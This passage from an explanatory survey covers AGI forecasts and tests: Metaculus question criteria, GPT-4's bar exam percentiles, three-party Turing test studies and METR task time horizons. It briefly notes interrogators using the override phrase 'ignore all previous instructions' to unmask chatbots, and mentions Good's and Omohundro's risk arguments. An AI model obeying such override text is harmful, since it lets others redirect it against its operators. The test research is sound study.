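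The criterion limits the hours spent on *Montezuma's Revenge* but not on anything else, so a developer could train a model on very similar games before giving it 100 hours on the real one. A system that passed this way would have shown less ability to learn something new than the criterion seems designed to test.

A "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could do all this would be enough to resolve the question, without a public demonstration. If people disputed the statement, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice would decide by majority vote. The official date would be the day the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, so the question could resolve to a past date. But a company gains little by making such a statement, and the question was still open in the second half of 2026, when Metaculus showed about 1,800 forecasters predicting a date.

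### A harder list and a harder conversation

The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (number 5121), opened on 23 August 2020. It also requires a unified system, but its four tests only have to be "completable by at least some humans". A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* gives most of the details.

| | Question 3479 ("weakly general") | Question 5121 ("general") |
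|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test of the Loebner silver type | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge or reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | At least 90% on average across the subjects of MMLU |
| Other skill | Learning an Atari game | Assembling a model car; programming |
| Human comparison | A typical college-educated person | At least some people |

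In the adversarial Turing test, judges are instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to unmask the machine. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. The question sets no minimum number of judges the machine must fool, so the administrators would also have to decide what counts as passing.

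The robotics test uses a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. The software must control suitable robotic hardware to assemble the car without help, following instructions written for people. This resembles Goertzel's coffee test, with the advantage that the finished car is easy to check. The programming test uses a set of coding problems called APPS and counts only the system's first answer to each. Alvin Ånestrand, who surveyed AGI forecasts on the forum LessWrong, found current systems closest to passing the tests of language and reasoning.

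The 90% mark on MMLU only loosely fits the comparison with "at least some humans". It is close to the designers' estimate of what experts in all the subjects would score as a group, and no single person had reached that level.

Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on Kurzweil's bet, also wrote another question in which conversation is the only test. Forecasters predict when an AI will pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, in which every human participant tries to keep the machine from passing. To pass, the machine must be rated more human than at least 20% of the human participants by at least 50% of the judges.

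This pass mark is lenient, and the difficulty of Barnett's test comes from the questioning. If there are five human participants, 20% of them is one person, so a judge counts in the machine's favour unless he or she ranks it last of all six. The machine can therefore pass even if half the judges correctly identify it as the impostor, which is three times the rate expected from random guessing. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules are harder to meet in this respect, because the machine must also rank at least as high as two of the three humans.

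### Why the predicted dates moved

In early 2020 the forecasters expected question 3479 to resolve around the middle of the century. The median later moved up to January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the first forecasts, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*. By the time the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the median had moved up to 18 October 2025. The question had not resolved by either date. The table gives the median on later dates, with the middle half of the forecast in brackets where the copies include it.

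| Date of forecast | Question 3479 | Question 5121 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (Jan 2026 – June 2030) | |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 – June 2045) |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | February 2033 (Mar 2029 – June 2041) |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 (Sept 2026 – Nov 2029) | 8 November 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |

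Between August 2025 and June 2026, while AI companies kept releasing stronger models, forecasters moved their expected date for weakly general AI 14 months later. According to Blockchain.News, Mollick remarked in March 2026 that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

The median forecast moved later partly because early dates passed without the question resolving. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put 25% of their probability before 9 January 2026. If they had only spread that 25% proportionally over the remaining dates, their new median would be the date by which the old forecast reached 25% + 75%/2, or 62.5%. That is halfway, in probability, between the old median of April 2027 and the old upper quartile of June 2030, and linear interpolation gives roughly November 2028. The actual median in June 2026 was about five months earlier,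 so the forecasters need not have become more pessimistic about AI.

The technical criteria help explain why the early forecast dates passed without the question resolving. One bettor in the "weak AGI" market cited "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" as reasons for betting against it. If no company will document its training data or set up the Atari test, the question can stay open however good the models get.

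Question 5121 offers a rough check on this, since it includes neither the SAT nor *Montezuma's Revenge*. From October 2025 to June 2026, the median for 3479 moved eight months later, while the median for 5121 moved four months earlier. If forecasters had lost confidence in AI generally, both should have moved later. This suggests that the delay was related to 3479's particular list of tests, or to the passing of early dates, which affects a near-term forecast much more. Chatbots that admit to being machines are a weaker explanation, because they would be a problem for both questions, and more so for 5121, where judges have two hours to get an admission.

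In the second half of 2026 both medians moved to earlier dates, by nearly ten months for question 3479 and more than two years for question 5121. None of the criteria explains a shift in both at once, so the forecasters had probably raised their estimate of what AI could do. Changed beliefs may also explain a previous move to later dates. The median for 5121 in October 2025 was about three years later than the 4 April 2030 given in one copy, probably from early that year.

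Some forecasters may not be predicting when AI will pass the listed tests. Several people who discussed these questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the forecasts are often quoted, doubted that everyone had read the detailed criteria. One worried that the term "AGI" brings to mind things that the criteria don't support. If some forecasters answer only the question's title, they will give dates for whatever they mean by general AI, and the median will mix several definitions.

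### Every task or every occupation

Anthony had turned to a list of tests partly because experts' answers to surveys varied so widely. In one survey he cited, half of the AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while a fifth thought it wouldn't become that likely until 2100 or later. Some of this variation reflects real disagreement about the future, but the wording of the question also makes a large difference.

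AI Impacts has asked researchers about full automation in two ways. It asks some when machines, without human help, could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asks others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In the 2023 survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

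The gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could also do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption by employers cannot explain the gap, since both questions ask when automation will be feasible, not when it will happen. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of everything a surgeon or a teacher does, while "task" suggests something small and well defined. The date given for "what AI researchers expect" can differ by 69 years depending on which question is quoted.

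Earlier surveys used a lower standard for HLMI, asking when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their dates can't be compared directly with those from AI Impacts. If HLMI seems to have moved closer or further away between two surveys, a change in definition may be the reason.

A list of concrete tests avoids this problem but still needs someone to judge the results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked whether machines had reached the smaller milestones in an AI Impacts survey, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur. It called this "hard and subjective", even though each milestone concerned just one skill. Question 3479 combines four skills with a rule that the system be unified, so it might need Anthony's panel of three.

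### What passing would leave open

Forecasters have warned against reading too much into these questions. One pointed out that question 3479 requires a single system to do four things that AI could already nearly do, and that this would not be enough to automate all human work. Another noted that even Metaculus's definition of fully general AI is much weaker than "transformative AI", the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's term for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A model could interpret pronouns, solve algebra problems and explore a pyramid in a video game and still be too unreliable or expensive for most employers.

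The list is no better as a warning of danger. Good's argument assumes a machine that can design better machines, and Omohundro's assumes one that pursues goals in the world and foresees the consequences. None of the four tests in question 3479 requires AI research, and the closest any comes to long-range planning is finding a route through 24 rooms. The programming test in question 5121 is closer to what Good had in mind, but solving set exercises still requires much less than designing a new AI system.

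Metaculus asks about the consequences of AGI in separate questions. In the second half of 2026, its forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI, with the middle half of the forecast ranging from about 8 months to nearly 10 years. For five years after AGI, they gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct and expected world economic growth of about 7.4% a year. The growth question had 35 forecasters, compared with roughly 1,800 for the date of weakly general AI.

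A system could also matter a great deal without satisfying either list. One forecaster gave the example of an AI that could automate all knowledge work but could not control a robot body. It would fail question 5121 because it couldn't build the model car.

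## Language models pass the exams and the short Turing test, 2022–2026

When Metaculus opened its question on weakly general AI in 2020, no program could pass a professional exam or keep up an open conversation with a stranger. By 2025 language models had done both. Researchers could then start to check how much else such a machine could do, which Turing and the exam builders had only been able to assume.

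### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Many American states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam, a 12-hour test with 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two practical writing tasks. The multiple-choice questions and the written work each count for 200 of the 400 marks. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reports that in December 2022 an OpenAI model scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice half. The model reached the average passing rate in evidence and torts, but overall it trailed human candidates by about 17%.

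OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for many other exams. The table compares some of them with the results of the previous model, GPT-3.5, which *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reproduces. The figures in brackets are OpenAI's percentiles, and the last column gives the share of each exam that OpenAI found in GPT-4's training data.

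| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Found in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213/400 (10th) | 298/400 (90th) | 0% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) | 39% |
| GRE Verbal (graduate school admission) | 154 (63rd) | 169 (99th) | 25% |
| GRE Quantitative | 147 (25th) | 163 (80th) | 35% |
| GRE Writing | 4/6 (54th) | 4/6 (54th) | 100% |

The bar exam result drew the most attention. A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it means little unless the reader knows which group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had documented the source of most of its percentiles but not the bar exam percentile. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned in a footnote that GPT-4's score was "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart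 from a recent sitting. Martínez found a chart that fits this description, from the Illinois bar exam of February 2019.

Many people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups, using an Illinois chart for the July exam and then national data on first-time candidates. For the national estimates, he assumed that scores follow a bell curve.

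| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | | |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

Every figure in the column for the whole exam comes from the same GPT-4 score of 298. The last figure is so low because it compares GPT-4 only with candidates who passed. If 62 of 100 first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 27 of the 100 fail, GPT-4 has outscored those 27 and 35 of the 73 who pass, or 48% of the people who can go on to practise law. The pass mark alone is enough to judge whether GPT-4 met the standard for a licence. The figure for candidates who passed is the closest to a comparison with lawyers, and on written work GPT-4 was near the bottom of that group.

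The written score is open to question. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score of 158 but found problems in how the researchers had marked the essays. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) adds that the researchers did not use the standard marking guides and presented only GPT-4's best performances. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that they rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile. Nobody disputes that GPT-4 improved greatly on GPT-3.5, and Martínez calls the improvement "an impressive leap".

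### Contamination, and what a clean score predicts

Contamination can raise a score without any gain in ability. Suppose a model can answer 60% of questions it has never seen, and 40 of the 100 questions on an exam were in its training data. If it remembers all 40 answers, it will score 40 + 0.6 × 60, or 76. The extra 16 marks come from remembered answers, so they don't help predict its score on next year's paper.

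OpenAI looked for this effect by estimating what GPT-4 would have scored on the uncontaminated questions alone. On the LSAT, a version of GPT-4 that could not process images scored 161 on the whole exam and an estimated 167 on the uncontaminated questions. On GRE Quantitative, its score rose from 157 to 161. A model that relied on remembered answers should have done worse on the uncontaminated questions, so these results count against the idea that GPT-4 had simply memorised the exams. They don't rule it out, because a search for copied text can miss reworded questions, and the uncontaminated questions may have been easier. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* also points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's finding of no contamination in the bar exam.

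Even a valid score predicts less for a machine than for a person. People take the bar exam without books, but GPT-4 had trained on so much text that, in Martínez's view, it was effectively taking an open-book exam. The exam also tests general principles instead of any one state's law, and it uses multiple-choice questions, which are not part of legal practice. Examiners can accept these gaps for human candidates, who have been to law school and can be expected to learn the local rules, but no one had shown that GPT-4 could do the same.

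GPT-4's results were also uneven in a way that would be strange in a person. It reached the 99th percentile on GRE Verbal but only the 54th on GRE Writing, and it fell between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on Advanced Placement English Literature, so its verbal score was a poor guide to its essays. Yet its score on the bar exam, which is half writing, had supposedly risen by 80 percentile points. *Brain in a Vat* suggested that the good results came from "cramming", or memorising without learning to reason, and tested GPT models on the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Researchers can check any later model for cramming by giving it an exam written after its training ended.

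### "Sparks" and "already here"

Later in March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They gave an early version of GPT-4 new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and concluded that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete version of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the paper explicitly claimed that large language models show a form of general intelligence. Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version of GPT-4. Many of the examples were also demonstrations without a scoring rule, so readers had to trust the team's choice of what to show.

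In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the claim without qualification in a *Noema* magazine essay titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They argued that older programs did the one job their makers had trained them for, while the new models could discuss almost any topic, in many languages, and follow instructions for tasks nobody had planned. To show that a machine can be general before it works well, they compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

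The comparison with ENIAC makes Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim hard to refute by listing mistakes, since ENIAC also made many. It also means that they and their critics could agree on everything GPT-4 did and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Aguilera Briones finds that the stronger arguments for AGI's arrival combine a premise about what systems can do with a premise about what AGI means, and usually leave the second one unstated. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did state that they were defining AGI by breadth. A critic who also requires reliability, or the ability to learn a new skill from a few examples, has to defend that requirement and can't simply point to another arithmetic error.

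### Jones and Bergen's Turing test

In March 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that two language models had passed a three-party Turing test in experiments run at the University of California San Diego. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 19 May 2026. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data.

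An interrogator sees a screen split into two chat windows, one connected to a person and the other to a program. Both try to seem human. The interrogator writes first in each window and can question both for up to five minutes, with at most 300 characters per message. The interrogator then decides which one is the human, rates their confidence and gives a reason. The program waits briefly before each reply so that its speed doesn't reveal it.

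The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 recruits from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human competing against the program. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, which typically lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

The language models received two kinds of prompt, or written instruction. The plain prompt contained an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, along with recent news and other facts that the participants would know. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and chosen the combinations that worked best. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the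 human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The benchmark is 50% because the interrogator talks to one human and one program and must choose which is human, so guessing at random would pick the program half the time. If the interrogator talked to one partner at a time, as in some earlier studies, there would be no fixed benchmark, because a trusting interrogator might call everyone human and a suspicious one might call everyone a machine. With two partners, those habits don't affect the result, because the interrogator must call exactly one of them human.

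A result near 50% could also mean that the interrogators weren't trying. To check for this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s. Interrogators identified the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so the method could detect a weak imitator. They still chose ELIZA in a surprising 23% of games. Some explained that it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI, so ELIZA benefited from their expectations of modern chatbots.

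Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which seems paradoxical for a test of resemblance. A rate so far above 50% means they could evidently tell the program from the person but mislabeled them. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so a program can seem more human than most of them, just as it might write better poetry. They also concede that the people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old. A score above 50% does not weaken Turing's argument, because a judge who prefers the machine has no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

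The questions asked are a better reason for caution. The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's specimen questions do, in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned style and the flow of the conversation far more often than intelligence. One of the more reliable signs of a human was not knowing something that any AI would know. Turing had foreseen that a machine would have to fake mistakes in arithmetic, and by 2025 faking human weaknesses had become a large part of the task. Jones and Bergen accept that the test may now measure how human a machine seems more than how intelligent it is.

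### Time, judges and prompts

Five minutes is short, and interrogators in the original experiment did somewhat better against LLaMa in longer games. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a further 396 games of exactly 15 minutes, with 205 people from Prolific and about 22 messages per conversation. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The number of messages made no difference to their accuracy. GPT-5's lead over the humans was much smaller than GPT-4.5's, but the longer games may not be the reason, because the models are different.

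In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen (2026) describe a three-party test with no time limit, run in Finnish in May 2026 with GPT-5.2. They expected the model to fail because it would have seen much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and three were undecided. In 23 exchanges, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that a participant was human, but they were right in only two.

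The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but this doesn't fully answer the complaint about time, because the participants were judging and answering at once and typically asked only five questions. A judge with Kurzweil and Kapor's two hours could ask many more. The sample was also small. Correct verdicts outnumbered incorrect ones by 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 33 points either way, so the judges could have been a good deal better than chance without the experiment showing it. Segersven and Henttonen also told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length, which they acknowledge may have helped it.

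Nobody in these experiments was a trained judge. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no more accurate. This is some evidence that ordinary experience doesn't help, but specialists with practice and a cash prize might still do better. Interrogators who typed nonsense, or told their partner to "ignore all previous instructions", were right more often than the rest, and a trained judge would presumably try these tactics first. The undergraduates were more accurate than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. The medium matters too. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that converse by voice, listeners judged each system to be human at most 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real English speakers and 70% for real Chinese speakers. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people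 who compared written group discussions identified the human one 61% of the time.

A more interesting objection is that the models relied on a prompt. GPT-4.5's score fell from 73% to 36% without its persona, so one could say that the researchers passed the test and the model only carried out their instructions. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. They still consider it significant that GPT-4.5 could not work out how to seem human when told that this was its goal. The Finnish experiment weakens the objection for later models, because Segersven and Henttonen described the study to the model and asked it to write the prompt. It wrote instructions to be brief, forget details and avoid "continual friendly validation", and with those instructions it matched the humans.

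### One set of results under five pass rules

A machine's result also depends on the rule for passing. In an invented example, 20 judges each question one machine and three people, then rank all four from most to least human. Each judge takes the candidate in last place for the machine. Two judges rank the machine first, four rank it second, five third and nine last, so it fools 11 of the 20 judges, or 55%.

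| Pass rule | The machine's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Goostman event: fool more than 30% of judges | 55% | Pass |
| Barnett: at least half the judges rank it above at least 20% of the humans | 55% rank it above at least one of the three | Pass |
| Kurzweil–Kapor: fool two judges in three, and rank well | 55% is less than two-thirds | Fail |
| Chance: judges name the machine no more often than they would by guessing | 45% name it; guessing gives 25% | Fail |
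| Turing, 1950: judges are wrong as often as in the man–woman game | Unknown without a second set of games | None |

The chance rule corresponds to Jones and Bergen's, with 25% instead of 50% because there are four candidates. Unlike the other rules, it has the weakness that a smaller experiment makes it easier for the machine to pass. Researchers usually say that a machine passes if the judges are not *significantly* better than chance, meaning that luck could easily explain their success. Judges who guess will name the machine nine or more times out of 20 only about 4% of the time, so here luck is a poor explanation and the machine fails. If four or five out of only ten judges had named the machine, luck would have been a reasonable explanation and the machine would have passed. This effect of sample size is one reason to be cautious about the result from 36 games in Finland.

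The choice also matters for the real results. GPT-4.5's 73% is above the 30%, 50% and two-thirds thresholds. LLaMa-3.1 fooled 45% of the undergraduates, which is not significantly below half, so it passed under Jones and Bergen's rule. It would have failed under a rule that required it to win at least half its games in each group.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The older exams were also becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, almost twice GPT-3's score and close to the designers' estimate of expert level. In January 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which MMLU's lead designer directs, responded with Humanity's Last Exam. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to the exam's 2,500 questions. One asks for a translation of Palmyrene script from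 a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird.

The organisers first tested the questions on leading models and discarded those the models could answer. This selection partly explains why all the scores were below 10% at launch in January 2025, so they do not show that the models knew less than a tenth of what experts know. Scores climbed quickly, and in November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search or other tools.

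Humanity's Last Exam was built to measure knowledge beyond the range of MMLU, not to set a new pass mark for AGI. Its designers wrote that a high score would show expert knowledge on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself indicate AGI or the ability to do research independently. No person could pass the exam, because hardly anyone knows both Palmyrene and hummingbird anatomy. Requiring a high score before calling a machine generally intelligent would therefore demand more than anyone asks of a human. A critic who accepted MMLU as the standard and then added this requirement would be moving the goalposts.

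### The *Nature* comment of 2026 and its critics

In February 2026, a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a specialist in data science and policy at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). According to an article for the university by Johnson, they take general intelligence to mean breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind or superintelligence, because no human has all of those. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, states the conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

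They propose no single test. Instead they describe three levels of increasingly demanding evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

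They credit the leading models with the first two and think it unfair to insist on the third. This avoids relying on one exam, since a trick that works in conversation is unlikely to win an olympiad medal too. They answer some familiar objections by asking whether the same standard would disqualify people. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that humans have false memories, and to the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. The Hawking example is weaker than it looks, because he had lived in a body for decades and the argument is about minds that never have.

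Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer one online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen's group of redefining AGI. They say that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that a high score on a known test is poor evidence of it because companies train models to do well on such tests. They also describe a study in which language models often agreed with people about how reliable news sources were, but were confident where the people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. Two systems can reach the same answers in different ways, so they may disagree on other questions.

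Their case is strongest on behaviour in new situations, which researchers can test, and weaker where they object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard, but that definition doesn't consider how an agent achieves its goals. Their example of a gamed Turing test is Eugene Goostman, and they don't discuss the three-party experiments. They also cite small economic effects, but their evidence is from 2023 to 2025, so it is of little use for judging later systems. Chen's group would also answer that profitability is not part of intelligence.

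Vannacci (2026), a pharmacologist at the University of Florence, attacks the comparison with people in *AI and the human mind*. He argues that we credit humans with intelligence because nothing else explains what they do, whereas a known process of statistical optimisation, which predicts the next piece of text, explains what language models do. To establish AGI, he thinks, one would need behaviour that this process cannot fully account for. But engineers know how they trained the models, which is different from knowing how a trained model solves a particular problem. Any computer's behaviour also follows from its program, so no computer could ever meet his criterion. Vannacci says he does not regard AGI as impossible in principle, but it is hard to see what evidence would satisfy him.

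Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* objects to the *Nature* comment's functionalism, the view that intelligence is a matter of what a system does. It describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, including an impulse to raise and resolve doubts. Jefferson set a similar requirement for a sonnet-writing machine in 1949, and no exam result could settle whether a machine met either requirement.

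Chen's group also treat autonomy as separate from intelligence. Danks, one of the four, thinks that AI systems acting in the world without a human in between raise urgent questions of responsibility, but the group do not count such independence towards AGI. A system could therefore meet the *Nature* comment's standard even if, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it could not pursue an aim without supervision. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues do count independence, and list the lack of persistent goals among the reasons current models fall short.

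## Which assumed capabilities came with conversation and exam skill

Whether a generally intelligent system must be able to act independently mattered less while people expected fluent conversation and independent action to arrive more or less together. That expectation rests on two premises:

1. A machine that can converse fluently about anything must have a general understanding of the world.
2. A machine with general understanding can also learn new subjects, carry out long plans and do research.

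If both are true, a machine that converses like a person is close to the machine early safety writers feared. None of those writers set out the whole inference. Bostrom came closest when he remarked that an AI with an adult's command of language would be at most a very short step from the rest of human intelligence. Good and Omohundro based their warnings on what a machine could do, so those warnings don't depend on the inference. But if the inference is wrong, passing a Turing test is weak evidence of how near the danger is.

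### What fluent conversation required

The first premise holds up fairly well if "understanding" means knowing enough about almost any subject to answer sensibly. ELIZA could keep up a short chat without such knowledge, but no keyword program could also answer questions on contract law and chemistry. The systems that eventually managed this had learned something about nearly everything people write about. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in his 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. He writes that critics had disputed whether language models passed the Winograd challenge legitimately, but that as far as he knew, nobody still claimed the models couldn't use pronouns correctly.

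"Understanding" can also mean being able to use knowledge in an unfamiliar situation and keep using it as the situation changes. A five-minute conversation of mostly small talk hardly tests that ability.

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4.5 had passed their Turing test. The same month, METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that AI agents, language models with tools for taking actions, could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's. METR thought the agents struggled to string many actions together more than they lacked the knowledge or skill for any single step. Machines could therefore pass for human in conversation before they could do an ordinary office job, which counts against the second premise.

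### How long a task AI can complete

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. One way to write the curve is

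*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds at 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

Those numbers are close to METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, gives its 80% horizon as four hours. GPT-4, which did so well on the bar exam in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes, so it could be expected to fail half the time at software tasks that took a professional that long. The 50% horizon grew more than 200-fold in three years.

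By METR's definition, the 12-hour bar exam is a collection of short tasks rather than one 12-hour task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks because a thousand people could each do one. A mistake in one bar exam essay doesn't affect the next, whereas a programmer who misdiagnoses a bug in the first hour may waste the next ten.

METR attaches several warnings to its figures:

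- The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.
- The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.
- The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Agents do worse on messier work, and worse again when people judge the result as a whole.
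- The task set can't measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed.

A tenfold increase in the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the 200-fold growth since GPT-4 was in the easier range below 30 minutes,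 but the later growth, from 30 minutes to most of a working day and beyond, was not.

### Benchmarks compared with real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how engineers and businesspeople share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Records from inside AI companies suggest this will take much longer. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how well agents did work assigned by the companies' own staff. He estimates that the agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure already allows for instructions that were ambiguous or impossible to carry out.

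The gap looks smaller at a lower success rate. According to an article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These agents could often do several hours' work but were seldom dependable, even on short tasks. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they asked agents to do as the models improved, so the figures for the two dates may not be strictly comparable.

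Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of benchmark results. Exam scores have the same limitation as benchmark results, because they measure performance on tasks that somebody has already defined and knows how to mark.

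### Learning something new

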